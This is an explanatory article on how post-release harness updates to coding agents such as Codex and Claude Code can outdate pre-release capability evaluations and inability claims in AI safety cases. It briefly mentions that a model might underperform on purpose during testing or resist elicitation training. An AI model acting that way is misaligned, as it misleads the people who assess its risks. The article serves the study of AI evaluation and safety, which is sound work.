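# How updates to AI agent products after release can outdate the capability evaluations done before it

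## What an evaluation before release shows about a model's limits

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. The company has to test because language models learn their skills from enormous amounts of text, code and practice tasks, and the people who train them cannot tell from the design alone which skills a finished model will have. If the tests find a dangerous ability, the company can add safeguards or hold the model back. If they find none, the company may conclude that the model lacks the ability, and may release it partly for that reason.

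After a model is released, many people use it through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model edit files, run programs and work through long tasks with little supervision. The companies keep improving these products, often within days or weeks of release, without changing the model. Whether a conclusion about the model's limits still holds after those improvements depends on what the original test established.

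A model snapshot is one fixed set of weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. On its own, a snapshot only turns input into output. The software around it, called a harness or scaffold, supplies instructions, tools and context, and runs the loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. A product agent is a snapshot together with the harness that a company ships to users.

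### An agent that fails a set of hacking tasks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous. It starts with a scenario in which a technical person without hacking expertise uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, performing as well as a more skilled attacker, whom the paper calls a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators can't test this on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe to run and should predict success in a real attack. The usual proxy tasks in cybersecurity are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to use hacking skills to find a random string hidden in a target system. A program can grade these challenges because the agent either finds the string or doesn't.

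Suppose (the figures are invented) that a developer has 50 such challenges, and that apprentices with only a search engine solve 20 of them. The developer then sets its capability threshold, the level at which its own rules call for stronger safeguards, at 20. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its member companies' practices, describes such thresholds as a core part of their safety frameworks.

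The developer gives the snapshot a plain harness, with a command line and a limit of 100 actions per challenge, and the agent solves 8 challenges. The evaluators then try to get a higher score from the agent, a process called elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, add a web browser, allow retries, and fine-tune a copy of the model by training it a little further on examples of solved challenges. The score rises to 13 but goes no higher.

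On that basis the developer announces that the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level. This is an inability claim, and it is much broader than the score of 13. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines such a claim as saying that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and every restriction were removed. Arguments that monitoring would catch an attack, or that the model would refuse to help, can hold even for a very capable model, but an inability claim fails as soon as someone gets the model to do what the developer said it couldn't.

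### What the usual order of work takes for granted

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. Users' conversations do not change the weights. On this account, the evaluation stays valid until the developer releases a new version, because users have the same model that was tested.

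The essay raises a concern about future models that would keep learning from their users, so that their weights would drift from what the evaluators tested. It treats memory and document retrieval as a separate matter, since a product that recalls a user's name is only looking it up and adding it to the model's context. This is right about the weights, but the 13 in the example also depended on a browser, a command line, a set of instructions and an action limit. Freezing the weights guarantees that the snapshot in month six is the one from the test, but not that these other parts are unchanged. The essay acknowledges that work on the wider system may continue even during testing.

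So the usual order of evaluation and then release also depends on the assumption that whatever people build around the model afterward will not increase its capabilities enough to matter. Developers can easily leave this assumption unstated.

### Three things "the model cannot do it" can mean

The developer's sentence might mean that the model cannot reach the threshold with the harness the evaluators used. The test settles whether that is true, apart from chance variation and errors in running it. But that claim gives almost no reason to release the model, because attackers don't have to use the evaluators' harness.

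The developer's sentence might mean that the model cannot reach the threshold with the best harness available on the day of the test. The test supports that claim only if the evaluators used a harness close to the best available. If a hobbyist had already published a harness with which the same snapshot would have reached 21, the sentence was false when it was written, even though nobody at the company knew.

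The claim that a model cannot reach a capability threshold might also mean that it cannot do so with any harness likely to exist while the model is in use. This meaning matters for a release decision because any harm would occur after release. Evaluators cannot test the claim directly, since they would have to run harnesses that nobody has written yet, so it always includes a forecast. Clymer and colleagues state this forecast as a separate premise in their argument: the system must stay incapable of the proxy tasks even as people modify it during the "deployment window", the period when it is in operation.

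A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw the model if harnesses improve faster than it forecast. Goemans and colleagues point out that it can't do this once it has published the weights, and they conclude that the argument for an open model needs more foresight from the start.

A developer's claim about a model's limits can be right on one reading and wrong on another, given the same results. Scores of 13 in the lab, 17 with the best public harness at the time, and 24 with a product update eight months later are consistent with one another. Only the score of 24 contradicts the claim that matters here, which is about the model's limits after release.

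### Why a failure proves less than a success

If the agent had solved 25 challenges, that would have settled the argument, at least for the proxy tasks. One successful run with one harness shows that the model has the ability, and no later discovery can change that. Clymer and colleagues also observe that a developer can demonstrate an ability by having the system perform, but that it is hard to show an ability is absent, because a system's performance may not show everything it can do.

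A score of 13 has many possible explanations. The model may lack the skill. The instructions may have confused it, a tool may have crashed, or the action limit may have cut off runs that were about to succeed. The model may also have refused some tasks or underperformed on purpose, a possibility both papers take seriously for more advanced systems. Each other explanation that the evaluators rule out makes the failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill. OpenAI also treats the result of one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

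Fine-tuning is the strongest check that Clymer and colleagues offer. If a model still fails after training on human demonstrations of the test tasks, they count that as strong evidence that it cannot do them, at least with the strategies demonstrated. They acknowledge that the model might succeed by a route that no demonstrator thought of, the training might not converge, the examples might be too few or too alike, and a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. They add that researchers do not yet understand the method's assumptions well.

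Goemans and colleagues ask evaluators to do as much elicitation as the imagined attacker could manage. Modest effort is enough to support a claim about amateurs, but a claim about skilled groups has to meet the most demanding standard, in which evaluators improve tools, harnesses and fine-tuning over many rounds, ideally until no known technique would predictably give a large gain. To keep up with known techniques, evaluators could watch the public leaderboards where people compete to build better agents. Goemans and colleagues concede that leaderboards give an imperfect picture, since some of the people with the best methods have reasons not to share them.

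This standard can cover only known techniques. An evaluation that fully meets it supports conclusions about what a model can do with the best harness available on the test date, but not with harnesses developed later. Evaluators are unlikely to anticipate those later harnesses, because a small team has a few weeks to predict what a very large number of users and product engineers will find over months or years.

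### How the safety-case literature took up the question

The papers by Clymer and Goemans belong to a small literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Operators in nuclear power and aviation have used them for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) re-examines the foundations of safety cases for AI and finds that major reports on AI safety take their definition of the term from two 2024 papers. The problem of later improvements came up in both of those papers.

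In March of that year, Clymer and colleagues wrote that a red team (the people who play the attacker) will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task. As a past surprise, they cited chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model reason in writing before it answers, which raised performance substantially. They suggested that a developer could either show a margin of safety wide enough that progress in scaffolding is unlikely to close it, or monitor that progress and withdraw the model if it became dangerous. The second option works only while the weights are secure.

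In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues listed the treatment of "post-deployment enhancements" among the open questions for inability arguments, citing a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues on such gains. Their sketch of a safety case gives a provisional answer. The developer states a buffer that covers one year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting, plus an allowance for further training, and must prepare a new safety case once events have used up the buffer. They also want developers to name in advance the events that call for an update, such as significant enhancements after release. They call the sketch an illustration and leave when and how to update a safety case to further research.

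The template from Goemans and colleagues followed in November and adds leaderboard monitoring. As a fallback for whatever the monitoring misses, it sets the threshold so conservatively that a rise in real-world performance would not by itself mean danger. It also contains a protocol for revising the whole argument when new kinds of cyberattack appear, but product updates do not trigger that protocol.

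Since then, how to include later improvements in a safety case has become more settled than how to measure them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built their templates on Clymer's components. A careful inability argument now includes a premise about later improvements, with a buffer and a condition for reopening the case. But a buffer of "one year of scaffolding" is a length of time, which a developer has to convert into points on a test, and none of the three 2024 papers provides the conversion.

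### Where developers still claim inability

*Safety cases at AISI*, an early statement of UK AISI's plans, said that arguments from capability evaluations were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the abilities those risks require. Buhl and colleagues expected these arguments to stop being enough as models crossed successive capability thresholds. By late 2026 this has happened in some fields but not others, as Anthropic's documents show.

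In cybersecurity, the subject of the 2024 template, Anthropic has largely stopped arguing that its models are incapable of serious harm. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of two products built on one underlying model, said that the model's abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. Fable, the public version, therefore passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. The successors work the same way, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits safeguards in cybersecurity and biology with making general release possible. A better harness cannot overturn a claim of inability that nobody makes any more, though it may increase what an attacker gains by getting past the safeguards. Anthropic does still make a narrower claim. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the test report released with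 that model in September, says the company saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

Anthropic still claims that its models cannot automate AI research, and critics dispute this. The company judged Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its research staff, and its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Unlike a task suite, such measures reflect the harnesses the staff actually use. When the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR, an independent evaluator, had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. Less capable models can be cleared by comparison. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 5 on AI research in June because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test.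 This reduces testing, but the weaker model's clearance then depends on whatever Anthropic assumed about harnesses when it assessed the stronger one.

The inability claim now matters most in biology, where Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached it. A model reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons. Anthropic says, with a good deal of hedging, that its models fall short of CB-2. In June it called the verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and in September it held its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic updated the threshold for novel weapons between these two verdicts, as its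 *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows.

In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz quotes results from its system card, for which teams, some of them experts, worked on demanding scientific scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still relied on barely relevant literature and overrated the novelty of small variations. Mowshowitz agrees with the company's judgment but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

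The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's capability. To that extent, the exercise measured the harness, and a later product update could fix the problems without changing the model's weights. The lapses of judgement look harder to fix with a new tool, and Anthropic's argument relies more on them, but nobody has shown that they would persist with a better harness.

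Elicitation was a weak point in the previous round too. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September, agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but criticises a test in which the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences with an allowance of one million tokens, the units in which models read and write text. That much output cost about $50. The human participants had two to three hours each, and the reviewers estimate that these participants received two to ten times the model's resources. The reviewers wanted to see how the model's score changed with a larger allowance. They also objected that the verdict relied on perhaps fewer than ten human experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of the verdict.

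The company introduced safeguards for Mythos 5 in response to both the threshold it found the model had crossed and the one it found the model had not, according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post from June. For Fable users, those safeguards can still prevent harm if the claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability is mistaken. Vetted organisations can get Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so in their case safety depends more on the vetting and on that claim being true.

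## What Claude Code and Codex gained after their models were tested

Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed records of what they add to their coding agents. Comparing these records with model release dates shows how often a company gave a model new tools, or more freedom to act, after finishing its tests of that model.

When a company releases an addition together with a new model, it could have tested the two together, although outsiders usually can't tell whether it did. Additions made after the model's release come after the pre-release tests, so they matter more for a claim that the model can't do something.

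### The Codex update of 16 April 2026

OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) describes a major update to Codex released on 16 April 2026, when, by OpenAI's count, more than three million developers were using it every week. On a Mac, Codex could now operate any application by looking at the screen, clicking and typing with its own cursor. Several agents could do this at once in the background while the user worked on something else. The app gained a built-in browser and more than 90 plugins, which connect Codex to services such as GitLab and Microsoft's office software. A memory feature, released as a preview, let Codex keep preferences, corrections and information that had taken time to gather. Codex could also schedule its own work and resume it later, "potentially across days or weeks".

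Outside reports largely agree with OpenAI's list, though Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app* puts the number of new plugins at 111. Not all users got every feature on the same day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI drastically updates Codex desktop app to use all other apps*, the Windows app could pull in information from other programs but could not operate them in the background. Business, education, British and EU users had to wait for the memory feature. At first, the browser was useful mainly for web pages running on the developer's own machine, and OpenAI said it planned to give Codex full control of it over time.

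OpenAI's announcement names the image generator that Codex would use, but not the language model, which was probably GPT-5.4. *Codex CLI Model Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post published nine days before the announcement, lists GPT-5.4 as the recommended default for people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account, the group that received the update. According to OpenAI's *Codex Models*, Codex uses a recommended model when the user hasn't picked one. Some users will have chosen GPT-5.3-Codex or a smaller model instead.

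OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and its system card on 5 March, so the tests were at least six weeks old when the update shipped. It did not release a separate coding model with a later system card in the meantime. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Romain Huet as saying that Codex and the main model had been a single system since GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, so GPT-5.4 was probably the default model for the new features for only about a week, but people could still choose it for much longer. OpenAI announced in its 31 July release notes that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on 31 August for users signed in with ChatGPT, but would stay available to anyone using an API key, the credential developers use for paid direct access. OpenAI therefore kept changing the product around GPT-5.4 for almost six months, and longer for some users.

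### What OpenAI had tested in March

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concludes that the model had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, defines that threshold as performing as well as a capable mid-career research engineer. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI already treated the model as High and relied on safeguards rather than a claim of inability.

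Three evaluations supported the conclusion about self-improvement. In Monorepo-Bench, the agent had command-line tools and Python, and had to reproduce changes that engineers had made to a large internal codebase. Hidden tests checked the result. In MLE-Bench, the agent received a virtual machine, a GPU and the data for 30 machine-learning competitions, and had to earn at least a bronze medal. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consisted of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The agent could use the code and records of past runs, and had one attempt to diagnose each problem.

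In the updated Codex, the same model could also use a graphical desktop, a browser, dozens of connected services and notes from earlier work, and it could schedule its own work. OpenAI's short descriptions of the three tests include none of these. OpenAI did warn in the card that longer runs or different scaffolding could reveal more capability than its tests had shown.

Some of the missing features probably matter more to this claim than others. Being able to click on windows adds little on a coding test for an agent that can already edit files and run programs from a command line. Memory and self-scheduled work are more relevant, because research engineers work largely on projects that last weeks. The model would also have needed a large improvement to change the conclusion. The best score by any model on OpenAI-Proof Q&A was 8.33%, achieved by the older GPT-5.2-Codex. The conclusion may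 well still hold after the April update, but OpenAI has published no measurement that would confirm it.

The card gives more detail about budgets for the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times in a harness that gave the model a Linux machine with hacking tools installed. The security company Irregular tested a near-final version of the model and allowed it up to 1,000 turns per challenge. It also used compaction every 100,000 tokens, replacing earlier parts of the session with a summary.

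On launch day, Codex already had a larger context window than that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* lists a standard window of 272,000 tokens, with experimental support for one million. Irregular may still have been right to compact early, since GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on one of OpenAI's long-context graph-search tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but only 21.4% with inputs between 256,000 and one million. The limit of 1,000 turns looks generous for a single challenge, and few users would try the same task 16 times. But a job that Codex resumes over several weeks could run longer than any test in the card.

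OpenAI knew before the April update that GPT-5.4 could operate a desktop computer well. It had introduced GPT-5.4 as its first general-purpose model with computer use built in. The model had completed 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, which tests desktop computer use, compared with 72.4% for people. The update gave this ability to ordinary Codex users on a Mac and combined it with memory, plugins and parallel agents.

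In the same announcement, OpenAI updated the OSWorld-Verified score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which was released in February. OpenAI had originally reported that the model completed 64.7% of the tasks. By March the figure was 74.0%, because OpenAI had added an API setting that passed screenshots to the model at their original resolution. Within about a month, the February figure was more than nine percentage points too low.

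### Whether OpenAI tested the model again

OpenAI appears not to have published a re-test of GPT-5.4 with the April features, or an addendum to its system card about them. The announcement of the update mentions no new evaluation. OpenAI revised the card on 24 April, eight days after the update, but that revision concerns how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's written reasoning. The section on dangerous capabilities has no revision date. OpenAI may have run unpublished internal tests.

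OpenAI has published system card addenda when it trained a model further. In September 2025, for example, it released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with extra training for programming, and referred readers to an addendum for the safety assessment.

The next full round of published tests came a week after the Codex update, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and covered the next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI also reran GPT-5.4 for some of the card's comparisons. In one, it took recordings of its staff's work with coding agents, had each model continue from the same point, and simulated the tools outside the codebase. This test was closer to real product use than a hacking challenge, but OpenAI used it to look for misbehaviour, not greater ability.

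OpenAI accepts that one set of weights can need more than one assessment. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that uses extra computing power for parallel attempts. OpenAI generally applies its GPT-5.5 results to both, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk. The same reasoning could extend to a harness that starts many agents in parallel, because it also uses more computing power on one problem.

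### Other additions to Codex

The April update was the largest of a series. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* shows that Codex gained skills (reusable bundles of instructions and scripts) in December 2025, the same month GPT-5.2-Codex came out. In January 2026, OpenAI turned on web search by default for local tasks without releasing a new model. Codex normally searched a stored index of pages that OpenAI maintains, but users who gave it full access to their machine got live results.

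Codex gained a desktop app for running several agents in parallel in February, a few days before GPT-5.3-Codex was released. It gained support for plugins in late March, about three weeks after GPT-5.4, so both the plugin system and the 90 or more plugins released in April are newer than GPT-5.4's system card.

OpenAI also kept extending features after their launch. A release in late October expanded memory, and in early November Codex gained the ability to use browser controls that require holding down a key. A feature's effect on an agent's capabilities can therefore keep growing after the feature launches.

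### Claude Code from February to September 2026

In February 2026, Claude Code gained automatic memory and agent teams, in which several sessions work on one job. Agent teams still had bugs about ten weeks later. Anthropic's *Changelog* for 18 April lists only one change, a fix for a crash that occurred when a team member asked for permission to use a tool.

Anthropic's *What's new* is a weekly digest of the features most likely to change how people work. Its 24 digests cover 23 March to 11 September, and only five announce a new model. The table lists the changes that most affected what an agent could reach, how long it could work or how many copies of it could work together.

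| Week in 2026 | Addition to Claude Code | New model in the same digest |
|---|---|---|
| 23–27 March | Auto mode in preview, in which a classifier decides on permissions in place of the user; computer use in the desktop app | None |
| 30 March–3 April | Computer use from the command line, in preview | None |
| 13–17 April | Cloud agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event | Opus 4.7 |
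| 11–15 May | A command that keeps Claude working until a stated condition holds | None |
| 25–29 May | Scripts, written by Claude, that coordinate dozens to hundreds of subagents | Opus 4.8 |
| 8–12 June | Subagents that start their own subagents, with background chains up to five levels deep | None (Anthropic released Fable 5 in the same month) |
| 29 June–3 July | Subagents run in the background by default; general release of Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's browser | Sonnet 5 |
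| 6–10 July | A browser inside the desktop app that can open any site | None |
| 3–7 August | Sessions that send each other messages; notice that auto mode would become the default on most paid plans on 14 August | None |
| 10–14 August | Subagents that inherit the whole conversation, on by default | None |
| 31 August–4 September | Computer use in the background on a Mac | Fable 5.1 |

Even the additions that arrived in the same week as a new model did not necessarily depend on it. Anthropic announced background subagents in the same digest as Sonnet 5, but described them as a change to Claude Code in general, so people still using Opus 4.8 presumably got them too. Opus 4.8 had been out for about five weeks by then. In that time its subagents had gained the ability to start their own subagents, and the built-in browser followed a week later.

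It is less clear whether the one-million-token context window counts as a gain made after testing. Anthropic announced it with Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, so those models had it from their first day in Claude Code. But in mid-April, the setup menus for two cloud services had already begun to offer it as an option for supported older models. How much context an agent uses also depends on when the product compacts the session. One of Anthropic's fixes in December concerned sessions that switched between a compaction setting of 400,000 tokens and the full million.

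Auto mode doesn't make an agent more skilled, but it lets the agent do much more overnight because it doesn't have to wait for approval. Capability tests normally run in an isolated environment where nobody approves each command, so auto mode probably brought the product closer to the test conditions. Evaluators have more reason to worry about hundreds of coordinated subagents than about auto mode, because a plain test harness may not provide those subagents.

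Anthropic's digests mention no new capability evaluation for any of these features, but this is weak evidence that none was done, since a safety team would not publish one in a digest for developers. The RNA test of Mythos 5.1 is stronger evidence of a gap between testing and the product. The test allowed one million tokens. The scripts that Claude Code had offered since May could start a hundred subagents, which would together pass that total after about 10,000 tokens each. Much of that work might be wasted on an RNA problem, but the product already allowed far more effort than the test did, even before any later update.

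### About one version number a day

Version 2.1.50 of Claude Code came out on 20 February 2026. *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects release notices, first recorded version 2.1.335 on 3 December. That is 285 version numbers in 286 days, or about one a day.

This figure overstates how often the product changed significantly. Anthropic sometimes skips version numbers. Its changelog for 10 to 18 April runs from 2.1.101 to 2.1.114 but omits four of the numbers in between. Four of the ten listed versions contain only one small change, such as showing a hint sooner during long operations. Most entries in the longer lists are fixes for display errors, crashes and problems with particular operating systems. The weekly digests better reflect the pace of substantial change, though they also include many conveniences, such as a radio station.

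Codex changes at a similar pace. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists nine releases of the command-line version and six of the desktop app between 27 October and 18 November. The November releases added voice calls, animated images and a screen for managing several agents, and fixed many bugs. Two of the nine command-line releases had no description of what changed.

Updates can also take abilities away. In version 2.1.335, Anthropic tightened the safety rules for computer use on a Mac. Claude now refuses more actions and has restricted access to more applications, and its permission to use the computer expires if unused for two hours. These restrictions limit what someone can do with the product as shipped, but not what the model could do in a less restrictive harness.

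The same version contains a command that searches other people's agent software for harness code written for older models, such as step limits or outdated ways of managing context, and proposes replacements. Anthropic evidently expects old harnesses to limit what newer models can do. The version before it in Releasebot's list, 2.1.333, gave more powers to "mods", extensions that let users add tools and agents to Claude Code or call the model directly. Both changes help outsiders make harness improvements that will not appear in Anthropic's changelog.

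### When the weights change under the same name

Outsiders cannot always tell whether only the harness has changed. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. Eight days later, it made the model available to developers with an API key and said, in a note added to *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), that "the underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated".

Someone who tested GPT-5-Codex in September and again in December might therefore have tested different weights in a different version of the harness. A higher score in December could have come from either change or both. The developer can separate the two changes because it knows which snapshot it served on each date, but an outside evaluator needs a fixed identifier for the snapshot as well as the product's version number.

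GPT-5.4 itself may also have changed after OpenAI tested it. In the system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that its comparison figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch. OpenAI doesn't say in either card whether GPT-5.4 changed between March and the April update to Codex. If it did, the tests in the March card are out of date because both the model and the harness changed; otherwise, the new harness is the only difference an evaluator has to measure.

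## How tools, context, subagents and memory raise what an unchanged model can do

An update to Codex or Claude Code may let the agent achieve more even if the model's weights stay the same. The agent works through a task in many small steps, and the harness determines what the model sees at each step, what happens to its output and how long it can continue. A weakness that ended a run during testing may hardly matter once the harness works around it.

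### Small gains per step on a long task

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single error ruins it. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 0.98⁵⁰ of its attempts, or 36%. At 99% per step, it completes 61%. A harness that prevents one error in every hundred steps would therefore raise the success rate by about two thirds.

The effect depends heavily on task length. With five steps, the same improvement raises the agent's success rate from 90% to 95%, which a test with a few dozen tasks could easily miss. With 200 steps, it raises the rate from about 2% to 13%. Evaluators who rely on short proxy tasks may therefore see almost no benefit from a component that would help much more in a long operation.

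Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so they complete long tasks more often than this formula predicts. A harness can also improve results by helping the agent correct its errors. If an agent that is 98% reliable catches and repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 99%, even though it makes as many errors as before.

### Tools

The harness gives a model a tool by putting a description of the tool into the context. When the model writes a request in the right format, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. With the right tool, the model can look up a fact instead of recalling it, or measure a quantity instead of estimating it.

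Even a simple image-cropping tool, which enlarges whatever region of a picture the model names, can raise a model's score substantially. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model scored 58.0% without the tool and 78.3% with it on LAB-Bench FigQA, a set of questions about figures from biology papers. Human experts had scored 77%. A developer who had tested only without the tool could have correctly said that the model read such figures much less well than an expert, but adding the tool to the product would have made that statement false.

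The older Opus 4.5 gained less from the same tool, going from 56.6% to 69.4%. The gap between the two models grew from less than two points without the tool to almost nine with it. So comparing models in a plain harness can miss a difference that appears once both have better tools.

The largest gain in Anthropic's recent system cards is on Chartography, a benchmark of 100 specialised chart types. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 29.6% to 83.0% when Anthropic gave it a cropping tool and a container (an isolated computing environment) with the image file and standard software libraries. On this benchmark, having the tools mattered far more than having the newer model. Opus 4.8 scored 75.0% with them, about twice what the stronger Mythos 5 scored without them (36.0%).

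Some tools help because they let the model check its work. In BenchCAD, the model sees pictures of a mechanical part from several angles and writes code to reproduce it. Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 would do better if it could render its draft and compare the result with the pictures. On a random sample of 1,000 parts, the average overlap between its part and the real one rose from 0.379 to 0.650 when it could do this, where 1 is a perfect match. The model also had a cropping tool in these runs, so checking may not account for the whole gain.

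On other tests, tools made almost no difference. With the same kind of tools, Mythos 5 went from 71.6% to 72.9% on ChartQAPro, another set of questions about charts. Opus 5 went from 90.8% to 91.3% on research-level mathematics problems. A tool helps only if it addresses what was causing the failures, so evaluators can't add a fixed number of points for "better tools". Letting the model reason for longer doesn't reliably make up for a missing tool either. On Chartography and BenchCAD, Opus 5 scored much higher with tools than with extended reasoning alone, at the same cost or less.

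A test can also include the right tool in a broken or restricted form. Anthropic found a bug in the zoom tool it used for OSWorld-Verified, the desktop-computer test. It fixed the bug, raised the model's output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, and tested Mythos Preview again. The company concluded that it had under-reported the model's performance. Because it made both changes together, nobody can tell from the result how much each one mattered.

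Adding tools can make an agent worse, because their descriptions take up context and the model may pick the wrong tool when several have similar names. BestHub's *Three New Ways to Tackle Agent Context Engineering with Claude’s Tools* gives an example in which the descriptions for five connected services took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. Anthropic's remedy is tool search, in which the harness loads one small search tool and the model uses it to find others when it needs them. According to BestHub, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% in Anthropic's internal tests, even though the model could already use all of the tools it was searching for.

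Another feature, programmatic tool calling, lets the model write one script that makes a series of tool calls. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* presents it as a way to save context. It may also make long tasks more reliable, because a loop in a script can replace dozens of decisions by the model, each of which could go wrong.

### Context

Everything an agent reads or writes takes up space in its context window. In a long session, the window fills with old search results, file contents and error messages, and the run stops unless the harness frees up space. An evaluator then records a failure, even if the model was making progress.

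Harnesses make room in the context window in two main ways. Context editing deletes old tool results and keeps the rest of the conversation. In compaction, once the context reaches a set size, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier text and continues from it. In its guide for developers, Anthropic pairs context editing with bulky documents and compaction with long analytical conversations.

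Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing alone improved performance by 29% on an internal set of multi-step search tasks. In a separate 100-turn web search test, it let agents complete work that would otherwise have failed when the context ran out, and cut token use by 84%. Anthropic does not give the scores behind the 29%. If the figure is relative, it could mean a rise from 40% to 52% or from 70% to 90%, which would have very different consequences for a capability threshold.

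Anthropic tested its models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and varied the total number of tokens they could use before they had to answer. The models compacted their context every 50,000 tokens. Opus 4.6's overall accuracy kept rising as the limit went from one million tokens to ten million. It didn't reach the limit on most questions, but a higher limit helped substantially on very hard ones. Opus 4.5 also benefited from a higher limit, but the older Sonnet 4.5 did not.

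A million tokens was enough for Sonnet 4.5, but not for the next models Anthropic tested in the same way. An evaluator who had tested only Sonnet 4.5 might have wrongly concluded that it was enough in general. A longer run helps only if the model can pursue a line of inquiry over many summaries.

OpenAI has reported that compaction improved a dangerous capability. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) says that GPT-5.2-Codex achieved the company's best result so far on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, partly because compaction let the model keep making coherent progress when its context window filled. OpenAI didn't publish a score with compaction turned off, so the size of the effect is unknown.

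Compaction in Codex depends on the model's training as well as the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the model as the company's first to be "natively trained" to work across several context windows. Adding compaction to an older snapshot without this training might help much less, but a snapshot with the training would look weaker than it is if tested in a harness without compaction.

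An agent can also make progress by leaving its work in files and starting again with an empty context. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on each program for five rounds. Each round started from the previous round's code, with a fresh allowance of up to one million tokens. The code passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first round and 93% after the fifth. An evaluation that stopped after one round would have recorded more than twice as many failed tests as one that ran all five.

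A larger context can make a model less accurate, as GPT-5.4's low scores on very long inputs illustrated. Anthropic's engineers call this "context rot" and report that it affects all models, though some decline more gradually than others.

Compaction also has drawbacks, since a summary may leave out a detail that matters 200 steps later, such as a password the agent found early on. Agents' contexts are usually compacted whenever they reach a certain number of tokens, regardless of what the agent is doing. *ACM*, a paper from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a design that lets the agent choose when to compact. What the agent removes goes into an external store that it can search later. Claude Code moved slightly in this direction in April, when Anthropic added a setting that lets users' own scripts block a compaction.

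### Many attempts at the same task

A harness can also give the model more attempts. If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). But someone or something has to recognise the successful attempt, because a result picked at random from the 20 still has a 5% chance of being good.

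A successful attempt at a capture-the-flag challenge is easy to recognize because it finds a hidden string. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A product that launched a dozen attempts in parallel would therefore add little to that score. It could add much more to the score on a test with one attempt per problem, such as OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

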